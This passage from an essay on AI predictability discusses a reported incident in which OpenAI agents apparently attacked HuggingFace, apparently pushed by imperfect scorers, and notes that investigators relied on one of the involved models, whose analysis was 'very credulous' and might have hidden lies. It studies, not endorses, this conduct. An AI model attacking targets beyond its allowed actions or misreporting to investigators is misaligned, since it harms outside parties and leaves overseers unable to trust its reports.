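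The explanation has limits, though. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The records were too long for people to read in that time, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. One investigator said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

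No one could have used these records to forecast the attack either, because they didn't exist until the agents had begun to act. We can learn from them what the agents were trying to do, but not why training had made them willing to do it, how they would have behaved with a different scorer, or whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. According to the report, at least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, so a forecast would also have had to allow for differences between agents.

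Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR proposed an investigation that could address some of these questions. Outside experts would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out how the agents' motives had arisen. Experiments that changed one condition at a time would provide evidence about causes even without a general theory, although someone would still have to judge how far the results applied to the next model.

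Some people had expected this kind of behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. General reasoning about agents and imperfect scores plausibly justified a warning. That warning could have been enough to justify stronger isolation, but it didn't identify which models would attack which target, or when.

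### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The argument that a theory of generalisation is necessary is strongest for systems whose first serious failure would be unacceptable, whose behaviour may change when people test them, and whose restrictions might not hold. Experience with such systems is a poor basis for assurance, so developers need another reason to believe that good behaviour will continue. This doesn't favour any particular theory, because the reason might come from singular learning theory or from a simpler rule about one class of systems, like the engineers' rule about boilers.

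Most everyday predictions do not require a theory of generalisation, though one may help. Researchers can use general scales to forecast success on many new questions, and clearer instructions can correct some failures. A theory might improve these forecasts, reduce the number of tests or show when a familiar method is about to fail. Gao's argument and the history of thermodynamics both support the weaker claim that a theory can help, even if full understanding proves impossible.

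None of these arguments shows that a theory would be sufficient. Even someone who knows exactly how a system works may be unable to predict it far ahead. For example, if a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to 4x(1 − x), a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one in a million can ruin the prediction after about 20 steps. An agent that works for days, responding to websites, people and other agents, may be similarly hard to predict, even with a perfect account of its network. A developer would also have to decide which outcomes are acceptable, and be willing to delay or withdraw a model when the theory predicts an unacceptable one.
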